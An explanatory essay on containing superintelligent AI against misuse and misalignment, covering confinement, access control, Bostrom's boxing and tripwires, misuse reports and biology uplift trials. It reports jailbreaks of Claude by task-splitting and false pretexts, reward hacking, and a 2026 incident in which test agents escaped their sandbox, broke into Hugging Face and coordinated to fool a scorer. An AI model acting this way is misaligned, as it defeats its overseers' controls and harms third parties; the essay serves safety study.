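# Containing a superintelligent AI to prevent its misuse by people

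## What does it mean to contain a superintelligent AI, and against whom?

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost every cognitive task. As far as the public knows, nobody has built one. Containing one means limiting what it can reach, who can reach it, and how far its capabilities spread. It could do great harm in two ways, and a limit that works against one may do nothing against the other.

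Misuse is a person deliberately using an AI system to cause serious harm, while misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims or taking actions that its developers and users did not intend. The same skill can be involved in misuse, misalignment and legitimate work. Suppose a model can find software flaws nobody else knows about and write the code to exploit them. A hospital could use it to find and repair the weak points in its own network. A criminal could misuse it to lock the hospital's patient records and demand a ransom. It would be misalignment if a developer told the model to score well on a test and the model, without being asked to, broke into the computer that holds the answers.

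Developers can train a model to refuse criminal requests. This internal safeguard helps, but it fails if the model does not behave as trained or if someone alters the model. An external safeguard, such as a separate program that screens requests or a locked server room, does not depend on the AI system behaving well. Oversight means that people or institutions watch an AI system and its users and have the power to intervene. An engineer who reads the flaw-finding model's logs but has no authority to shut it down does not meet this definition.

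### Three boundaries

People use the word "containment" for at least three boundaries, often without saying which they mean.

**Confinement** keeps the system from acting on the outside world. The developer might run the flaw-finding model in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything else, and let out only written reports of the flaws. Whether a sandbox would hold a superintelligence is disputed.

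**Access control** keeps people from reaching the system, which requires both vetting customers and guarding servers. Customers send requests to a model on the developer's computers, so the developer can check who they are, refuse them, or close their accounts. Someone who has the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run and alter the model on their own machines, where the developer can't do any of this. The restricted releases of 2026, in which developers opened certain models only to selected users, rely on access control.

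**Limits on spread** keep the capability from appearing elsewhere, mostly in other models. If a competitor trains a model that is equally good at finding flaws six months later, or releases one as an open-weight model that anyone can download, the original developer's safeguards don't protect anyone from that model. The tools for limiting spread are export controls on computer chips, licences for developers, and treaties.

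The table sets these boundaries against five possible sources of harm from the flaw-finding model or one like it.

| Source of harm | Confinement | Access control | Limits on spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal user, who asks for a way into a hospital's network | Little use: the answer is the weapon, and it leaves by the permitted channel | Main barrier: identity checks, refusals, closed accounts | Also necessary, or he goes to an equal model elsewhere |
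| Thief, who copies the weights | Some use: an isolated machine is harder to copy from | Main barrier: guarded weights | Some use: a thief short of chips can run fewer copies |
| Insider, who works for the developer | Weak: he may be the one who runs the sandbox | Partial, and only if no single person has full access | None |
| Rival developer, who trains an equal model | None | None, unless the rival depends on theft | Main barrier |
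| The system itself | Main barrier | Some use: fewer people for it to deceive or persuade | None for this system, though fewer like it would exist |

Cutting a machine off from the network hampers both the thief outside and the system inside, so one measure can serve two purposes, but the purposes can also conflict. A company that sells the flaw-finding model to thousands of vetted customers over the internet may have good access control and very poor confinement. None of the three is strong against the insider, because somebody has to control access.

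### Bostrom's boxes

The older literature was about danger from the AI itself. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an "Oracle AI", a system that does nothing except answer questions. They were concerned about a superintelligence with great power over the future and possibly flawed goals.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the idea further in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to John Danaher's summary of the relevant chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Bostrom starts from a familiar problem in economics. A person who hires an agent, say to find a house, cannot fully check the agent's work, and the agent's interests differ from his own. An AI project has this problem twice. Its sponsors must make sure that the engineers do what the sponsors want, and the engineers must make sure that the AI does what the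 engineers want. On Danaher's account, the first problem is a standard one, and Bostrom concentrates on the second. His scheme therefore gives little attention to insiders and leaves out criminal customers.

Bostrom offers two families of solutions. Capability control, as EA Forum's *Capability control method* defines it, restricts what the AI can do, while motivation selection tries to restrict what it wants to do. Either would have to be in place before the system became superintelligent, since afterwards it might be too powerful for anyone to constrain. Capability control comes in four kinds:

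- **Boxing** limits the system's contact with the world. Physical boxing might include a metal cage that blocks radio signals, because a computer could generate them by moving electrons around its own circuits. Informational boxing might allow only typed questions and "yes" or "no" answers.
- **Incentives** arrange the system's surroundings so that cooperation pays.
- **Stunting** holds the system back with slow hardware, little memory or a narrow diet of data.
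- **Tripwires** are tests and detectors that trigger a shutdown, for instance when the system tries to communicate outside its box or gains a skill faster than expected.

Bostrom's most intricate proposal uses incentives. Engineers build an AI whose only final aim is to receive secret strings of numbers, called reward tokens, which its keepers would destroy if it tried to seize them. The first token gives the AI 99% of all the value it could ever obtain, the second gives 99% of the remainder, and so on, so the next token is always worth far more than all the later ones combined. If disobedience carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token and cooperation carries less than 1%, an AI that maximises its expected value will cooperate. All the later tokens together are worth only 1%, and it would earn most of them by cooperating anyway. Bostrom did not think this was sure to work, partly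 because the AI might come to distrust the people who hold the tokens. The scheme depends on those people, so they need to be guarded as well.

These methods also make a system less useful. The flaw-finding model, for example, would be safest if nobody could send it software to examine, but then it would find no flaws. Danaher notes in a summary for IEET that some sponsors and developers may not accept this loss of usefulness.

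*Superintelligence 13*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, raises the objection that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem to stall a superintelligence without giving anyone a safe way to use its full powers. An unconstrained AI could then overtake the controlled one as soon as someone else was less careful. The guide acknowledges that this may be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI might still be useful enough to help its owners reach a more stable situation. In the discussion below the guide, a political scientist complained that other participants kept writing "we" and "us", when politics always includes "them" too and rogue states can hire technical talent. Confinement addresses neither problem, because it restricts only the system being confined.

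### Suleyman's containment and Schmidt's army base

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, gave "containment" its broader meaning. Suleyman and Bhaskar's *The Coming Wave* (2023) defines it as the ability to monitor, curtail, control and possibly shut down technologies. Their "containment problem" is the tendency of technology to spread widely and to have effects that nobody can predict or control. They argue that almost every important invention has become cheaper and easier to use and has spread everywhere. If AI and synthetic biology do the same, they could give many kinds of "bad actors" the means to cause a catastrophe. The book's first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and its thirteenth "Containment Must Be Possible".

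Suleyman (2023) concedes in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, an extract from the book, that a sealed "magic box" may be necessary in extreme cases such as rogue malware or pathogens. He generally uses "containment" more loosely, to mean an interlocking set of technical, social and legal mechanisms. He lists questions for judging how hard a technology will be to contain, and most of the answers suggest that the flaw-finding model would be hard to contain. It is software that can be copied for almost nothing, it has many legitimate buyers, and a state that got it first would gain an advantage over its rivals and be reluctant to give it up. However, advanced chips need specialised and highly concentrated materials, machines and knowledge, which Suleyman thinks helps containment in the near term. He wants regulation but does not expect it to be enough, since it does not stop motivated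 bad actors or accidents.

He modeled this on existing controls on dangerous or strategic technology. In an interview for Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he pointed to aircraft, which a strict licensing regime has made extremely safe. He also suggested that the thinking behind export controls against China could apply at home, to limit who develops the most powerful AI.

Two years later, Suleyman (2025) applied the word to the machine itself. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he asked how anyone would "contain (secure and control)", let alone align, a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. By aligning it he meant making it "care" enough about humans not to harm them. He mentioned bad actors as a further complication. Even the author most associated with the term has used it for different boundaries, so a reader who meets a call to "contain" AI has to ask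 what the author wants to keep away from what.

In Noema's May 2024 interview *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, gave perhaps the most literal picture of containment. He suspected that both the United States and China would eventually have a small number of extremely powerful computers on army bases, with a nuclear power source, "surrounded by barbed wire and machine guns". He worded this as a prediction, although people sometimes repeat it as a proposal, and he added that it made sense to him. His reason was that the machines would be capable of more than a government would want to give its competitors, or its own citizens "without permission". This implies that some citizens would get permission. He also expected many weaker systems to remain widely available.

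Barbed wire would stop a thief who came in person, but not one who broke in over a network or a licensed user with bad intentions. Schmidt did not say whether the computers would have any connection to the outside. Elsewhere in the interview he worried about the system itself, and talked of pulling the plug if AI agents began to communicate in ways that humans could not understand. He was also firm that a base in one country would not be enough. He told Noema that open-weight models go straight to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and that the problem of limiting the spread of the more powerful systems was "not yet solved".

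### Where AI stands in December 2026

Bostrom, Suleyman and Schmidt were writing or speaking about a machine that did not exist, but it may exist soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published a forecast on 10 November for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027". All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the best human team in the world and no AI. They also put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Such AI would be close to a superintelligence, which would have to greatly exceed the best humans rather than just beat them.

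The forecast relies most on evidence from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that the developer Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it has historically, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, has accepted that the company's redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned of possible errors, although they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions. The more cautious of their simple extrapolations gives mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher, but a year's difference adds little time to plan safeguards.

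They also warn that if developers train such a system soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and maybe even the weights. Stolen weights would give the thief the flaw-finding model itself. With a stolen recipe, the thief in the table could train his own model and would become a rival developer, whom guarding the original weights can't stop.

Since there is no superintelligence to test, all the evidence on safeguards comes from weaker systems, mainly the frontier models (the most capable of their time) of 2025 and 2026. How well that evidence applies to a superintelligence depends on the boundary being tested. If a sandbox holds today's flaw-finding model, that is only weak evidence that it would hold a far more able superintelligence, while a failure today is a bad sign unless someone can fix the cause. Access control is meant to stop criminals, thieves and insiders,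 who do not become cleverer merely because the model they are trying to reach does. Tests against them should therefore be more informative, at least until the attackers have powerful AI of their own.

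## Why do some people think human misuse is the main danger?

The case for worrying about people first runs in four steps:

1. Some people want to kill or injure others in very large numbers.
2. Most of them have failed, or never tried, because they lack the skill.
3. A capable AI that does what its user asks would supply the skill.
4. Making AI more obedient therefore does not remove the danger, and may add to it.

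The fourth step separates this argument from the older worry about a machine with bad goals. If engineers solved that problem completely and built a superintelligence that did whatever its user wanted, it would plan an epidemic on request as competently as it would plan a vaccination campaign. It could do this without having hidden aims or trying to escape containment.

### Franzen and Amodei

In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, an article for the news site VentureBeat, the journalist Carl Franzen (2026) sees a much higher risk in people sending an AI on a destructive mission than in AI itself causing human extinction. Those people could misuse an existing AI or train one for the purpose. Franzen, who points out that he is not an AI researcher, believes that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's continued existence. If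 one did turn hostile, he thinks people could fight back with other tools, including equally powerful AIs on their side.

His first reason is hard to reconcile with his conclusion. An AI that valued humanity too much to destroy it should also refuse to help a person who wants to. The danger would then come only from weaker systems, or from systems that people deliberately trained to be hostile. But if people can train a very intelligent system to be hostile, intelligence does not guarantee goodwill, and training might also produce hostility by accident. The four steps above don't need this premise, and the argument is better without it.

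Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the case in more detail in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He assumes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can work alone for weeks, order materials and direct experiments, and its owner can run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. He worries about what this would enable individuals to do. A virologist with a PhD may be able to do terrible harm but is unlikely to want to, while a "disturbed loner" may want to but lacks the discipline or the skill. In the passages that Gizmodo reports, Amodei argues that AI would raise the loner to the virologist's level. His example is Aum Shinrikyo, the religious movement that released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 14 people. If everyone had access to such an AI, he suggests, little would stand in the way of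 a similar or deadlier attack.

According to the extracts in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he worries by far the most about biology because it could be so destructive and is so difficult to defend against. He also concedes that many terrorists are relatively well educated, which weakens the second step a little because a general education can't be what they lacked.

Amodei only partly shares the view that misuse is the main danger. Of the five kinds of risk he describes, one is that the system itself develops unpredictable or misaligned goals, and another is misuse by governments and other large actors. He also warns readers not to take any of his scenarios as certain, or even likely.

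### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

Part of the argument for this view is older than current AI systems. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what would have happened if nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make. In his thought experiment, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments might ban research in nuclear physics, or try to get rid of all glass, metal or sources of current. Societies might split into factions and fight until nobody could build another bomb. In reality a bomb needs rare materials and large facilities, but nobody knew that before physicists did the research.

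Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States have a limited ability to stop individuals and small groups from doing what is illegal.
- The world has no reliable way of solving global coordination problems.
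- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Threats of punishment do not deter them, so everyone else is safe only as long as they lack the means to do it.

Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of vulnerability. The kind that matters for misuse by individuals is "easy nukes", and his more realistic example of it is a set of do-it-yourself biology tools that anybody with basic training could use to kill millions. In other kinds, a new weapon might reward whichever state strikes first, or a profitable process might do enormous damage that nobody can regulate. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson quotes Bostrom's caveat that arguing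 for the truth of the hypothesis is not a primary purpose of the paper. The paper describes a way things could go wrong but doesn't estimate how likely that is.

A capable AI could make a weapon easy to build without any new discovery in physics or biology, because the builder would have an expert to consult at every stage. How much this helps depends on what else the weapon requires. An AI tutor can't supply enriched uranium, but an attack on a computer network needs almost no materials.

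### The arithmetic of many users

If only a tiny minority is dangerous, the number of people with access becomes important. Suppose that each user of a system has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe with it in a given year. The chance that a particular user does not is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of *N* users does is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

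If *p* is 1 in 10 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, a million users give a chance of about 9.5% a year, and a thousand vetted users give about 0.01%. Over ten years, the chances rise to about 63% and 0.1%.

The formula assumes independence, meaning that one user's success does not change another's chances and that nothing affects many users at once. This may not hold in practice. If one person finds a way around a safeguard and posts it online, thousands of others can use it the same day. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance each year that such a trick circulates, that it raises every user's chance of causing a catastrophe to 1 in a million, and that the chance is zero without it. The average risk per user is the same as before, but the chance of at least one catastrophe falls to 6.3%, because the expected harm is concentrated in the years when a trick circulates, and those years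 may bring more than one catastrophe.

The risk can also come from just a few users. If ten of the million users have a 1% chance each and the others have none, the overall chance is 9.6%, almost the same as before. A shorter list of users then lowers the risk only to the extent that it excludes those ten. If all ten pass the vetting, the chance is still 9.6% with a thousand users.

The argument depends on *p*, which nobody has measured. The relevant evidence comes from cases of misuse that developers have caught and from trials in which researchers gave AI to novices and observed what they could do.

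### Spies, thieves and propagandists

Cyberattacks face few physical obstacles, so if AI does supply skills that attackers lack, the effect should appear there early. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it.

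Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work. The operators got around this by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude needed no bad aims of its own to take part, because the operators had misled it about what it was doing. It sometimes slowed them down by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery, so people had to check its results.

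These operators were well-resourced professionals, so the case is better evidence that AI saves experts labour than that it turns amateurs into experts. The newest material on the second claim is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One of its headings reads "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Anthropic bases this on a politically motivated hacker, several people seeking money and a state espionage operator. Each sustained a campaign against many victims, which Anthropic judges would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

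The criminals in the September report were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They broke into a software provider and took data from roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. They also reached systems at an airline holding tens of millions of passenger records. The espionage operator, whom Anthropic links to Russia, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. His AI agents monitored whether security products detected his malware and rebuilt it until they no longer did. This makes it much harder for defenders to slow an attacker down by learning to recognise his tools.

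The attackers in these operations used models from Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which have tighter safeguards.

Anthropic found similar evidence in a larger sample of 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones in how well they organise AI agents to work together, rather than in technical skill. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary of the study, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of the accounts had used AI to write malware. The study covers only users whom Anthropic caught, so it can't establish how common misuse is. Outsiders also can't check the company's estimates of how much the AI contributed.

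AI seems to have added less to propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate fake think tank, with copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. The campaign appears to have reached relatively small audiences. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October, covers one Russian and one Iranian campaign. The Russians had set up a false research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published was produced by local employees who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Propagandists were never short of fluent text, so AI that writes it removes a smaller obstacle than AI that writes malware.

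### Five biology cases

Anthropic's September report also contains five biology cases, which the company believes are the first that a private company has published. In one, somebody asked Claude to help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Civilian researchers seemed to be behind the project, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the requests. In another case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude to draft a complete application in about an hour, for work on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The proposed work aimed to weaken a virus, and the safeguards let the application through.

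The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them meant harm. It says the cases are evidence that researchers with links to "state actors of concern" routinely evade its controls, but not evidence of an imminent biological threat from Claude's help. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar whom Gounder (2026) asked about the cases in *Anthropic report*, was more cautious still. He said that all the pathogens were existing public health threats, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. The scientists might have used false accounts to keep their work secret, he said, or because they were in blocked countries and wanted the best tools for their careers.

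The five cases therefore give little support to the first step of the argument. They are relevant to the third, because they show experts using AI for advanced work on dangerous viruses and getting varying amounts of help. Anthropic estimated that its weaker models gave one bird flu researcher mostly clerical help. In 2025, tests clearly showed that models such as Claude Opus 4 could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but the company acknowledges that it can no longer give that assurance for its current models.

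### Novices in the laboratory

The loner in Amodei's example has no laboratory experience, so the most direct test of Amodei's claim is to put such people in a laboratory. By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists at solving practical problems in their own specialities, but METR (2026) notes that nobody knew whether a novice could turn such answers into laboratory results.

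*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices do laboratory biology. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were given goals but no instructions, and the people judging the results did not know which group had produced them.

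Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect in either direction. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

The more detailed measurements slightly favour AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues monitored. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, but the range of 0.74 to 2.62 included no improvement. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

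Many people read this as proof that hands-on skill, or "tacit knowledge", protects the public. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) challenge that reading in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, based on the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one core task, participants had to choose the right components on a computer before assembling them by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made the manual work look like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered several components and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used components and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

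Many of the failures therefore happened before manual skill mattered, partly because the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect that future trials could find a larger effect, but this is still a prediction. The 29 may have been more careful than the others in every respect, so 41% is an upper estimate of what the rest might have achieved.

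*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak and co-authors, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational skills, and that biosecurity specialists rely too heavily on attackers being inexperienced. The argument is based on professional judgement from about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, rather than on a trial. In the one large trial, more than nine in ten participants failed to complete the core sequence of tasks.

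AI already makes novices much better at biology tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with AI and some with the internet only. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had answered four of the question sets without AI, spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question, and the novices with AI outscored them on three. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The sample was small, and ten people did most of the written tasks.

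The other trials had mixed results. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites two early ones, from OpenAI and the research organisation RAND, in which AI made no statistically significant difference to people planning a biological attack. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result from a much bigger trial of newer models, in which 527 teams played attackers with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and 67 experts graded their work without knowing who had used AI. The benefit from AI was below the danger threshold overall, but slightly above it for radiological weapons. Biological weapons raised the least concern. The same paper lists an earlier controlled trial with a more worrying result, in which Claude Opus 4 improved performance by a factor of 2.53 and the smaller Claude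 Sonnet 4 by a factor of 1.70.

Part of the disagreement comes from the trials' different baselines. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compared novices who planned with the company's new model, Beam, with novices who used an existing model, Kimi K3. The Beam group scored lower, but Reflection says that the trial was small and covered a single pathogen, and that the difference was not statistically significant. The trial also measured only whether Beam adds to the existing risk, which is a narrower question than the other trials addressed. If every developer measures its model against the last one, each can truthfully report little added risk while the total help available to a novice keeps rising. Reflection has begun trials in a real laboratory with more capable models, but these trials are at an early stage.

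### The objection from a quiet record

The harm in these reports consists of stolen data, fraud and propaganda, none of which approaches a catastrophe. The formula for many users makes this a serious objection. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If each of them had a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, there would be about 70 catastrophes a year on average. Even if each person's chance were only 1 in 230 million, the probability of at least one catastrophe in a year would be 95%. The models that most people now use must therefore be far less dangerous, per user, than the illustration assumed.

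That limit applies only to the models people have already used, with the safeguards they had. *p* differs between systems, and a more capable one could have a much higher *p* from its first day. A system with fewer users would also give less warning. If the chance of a catastrophe were 9.5% a year, the chance of five years without one would still be about 61%, so a few years without a catastrophe would be poor evidence of safety. Bengio and colleagues report that, even without a catastrophe, several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

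The people caught misusing AI so far have been thieves and spies, who want money or secrets and would gain nothing from a catastrophe. Their cases show that AI is supplying skill and labour to people who want to do harm, but provide almost no information about the few who would kill indiscriminately, whose number determines the size of the danger.

The disappointing results of 2025 are only limited reassurance about a superintelligence. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using the same models, because the novices did not know how to use them well. People in the laboratory trial also struggled to get accurate answers. A superintelligence that took charge of the project, noticed its user's errors and told him what to do next would remove much of this difficulty. The physical obstacles would change less. An attacker would still need equipment,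 materials and a place to work for weeks without attracting attention, unless he could hand the work to an automated laboratory. He would also need persistence. Even in a trial where participants had a free, fully equipped laboratory and nothing to hide, 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions.

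## What is the case that the system itself is the main danger?

The case for fearing the system itself starts with how developers train AI models, and it would apply even if every customer and employee meant well.

Much of a frontier model's training is trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the flaw-finding model earns a point each time a checking program records a break-in to a test machine. Its developers want it to find flaws, but the algorithm adjusts the weights based only on the points. If the model finds a way to make the checking program record a break-in that never happened, training makes that behaviour more likely too. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes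 an early example from a boat-racing game, in which an AI learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

Developers also can't be sure from scores what a model has learned. One version of the flaw-finding model might aim to find flaws, and another might aim to make the checking program record a success. Both get the same score as long as neither can tamper with the program. The difference appears only when tampering becomes possible, which may be after the developer has released the model.

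### From a wrong aim to a struggle for control

A wrong aim can become dangerous because very different aims give a system the same reasons to gain access and avoid interruption. Computing power, money and passwords help with almost any task, and a system can't finish a task if somebody switches it off. Bostrom called this pattern instrumental convergence. It does not require a survival instinct or a love of power. Even if the flaw-finding model aims only to pass its test, it has a reason to prevent an engineer from stopping it before it passes.

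An AI system has a stronger reason to seek control under some goals than under others. If its goal is to complete one small job and then stop, it would gain little from controlling a power grid. But a system whose goal is to get as high a score as possible for as long as possible could always use more resources and protection.

Today's models are not very good at holding on to power, so an engineer can usually shut them down. A superintelligence would be better than people at gaining access and at anticipating how they might try to stop it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about this for many years, draws the most pessimistic conclusion. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones, and that the expected outcome of building one with anything like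 current methods is human extinction.

MIRI uses examples to support the first part of its case, that AI will not stop at the human level. AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to outplaying every human in three days. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. These are good reasons to expect that machines will far surpass people, but they are not evidence about what the machines would aim for. AlphaGo Zero was superhuman at Go and never tried to prevent people from shutting it down. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether training produces aims that developers did not choose, and whether models act on them.

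### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, so he is criticising a method he knows well. He also adopted the more alarming view only recently. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) says he had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe.

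At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano spoke of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By his definition, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), AI systems in a takeover pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

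A week later Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers race ahead without precautions. He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but spoke as a private citizen. These figures are his personal judgements and are not based on a formula or a record of past takeovers.

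His main reason, reward hacking, is easier to examine. The problem gets worse as models improve, because a rater can reward only what he can recognise. If the flaw-finding model wrote a convincing report of a flaw that did not exist, a rater who could not follow the code would give it the highest score. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, compared supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult.

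Christiano does not think the problem is hopeless. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better scoring to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He hopes AI systems will help find the solution.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. Without direction from any person, the models left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

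OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators wrote in *the hugging face attack surprised me*, a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, that it might be the last such warning. Members of the US Congress introduced an "AI Kill Switch" bill the same month, as Rep. Ted Lieu's office notes in *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

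OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the test to measure what the models could do. It later found that the instructions and surrounding software of its public product could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during such a test. It also found that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Both findings come from the company's own checks after the event, when it knew what to look for.

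They are good evidence that external safeguards work on these models. They are less reassuring about building a superintelligence, because every model exists inside a company before it becomes a product with those safeguards. OpenAI's models had already begun communicating without permission during training in May. One of its teams noticed some of this activity late that month, but the managers who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant it was.

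The second mitigating fact is that the models were trying to score well on a test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with one another during the incident. An honest attempt at an impossible task scores nothing, so any trick that might work has a higher expected score unless the scorer also gives credit for stopping and reporting that the task is impossible. OpenAI now intends to give that credit.

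The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, saw something similar when it accidentally gave a model an impossible task. According to AISI, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's test systems, but it did no damage.

### Did the models have goals of their own?

One can argue that they did not. OpenAI designed the test, trained the models to succeed at such tests, and got models that would not give up. Nobody has reported evidence that the models wanted to be free or were hostile to Hugging Face.

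But OpenAI had instructed each agent, meaning one running copy of a model with its own task, to use only a specified flaw in a specified program. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that were in contact with one another as it gathered pace, more than 90% soon joined in, although they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. Their main purpose was to learn how to fool the scorer, which they believed would check how they had obtained their answers. The scorer did not check this, so the extra effort gained them nothing.

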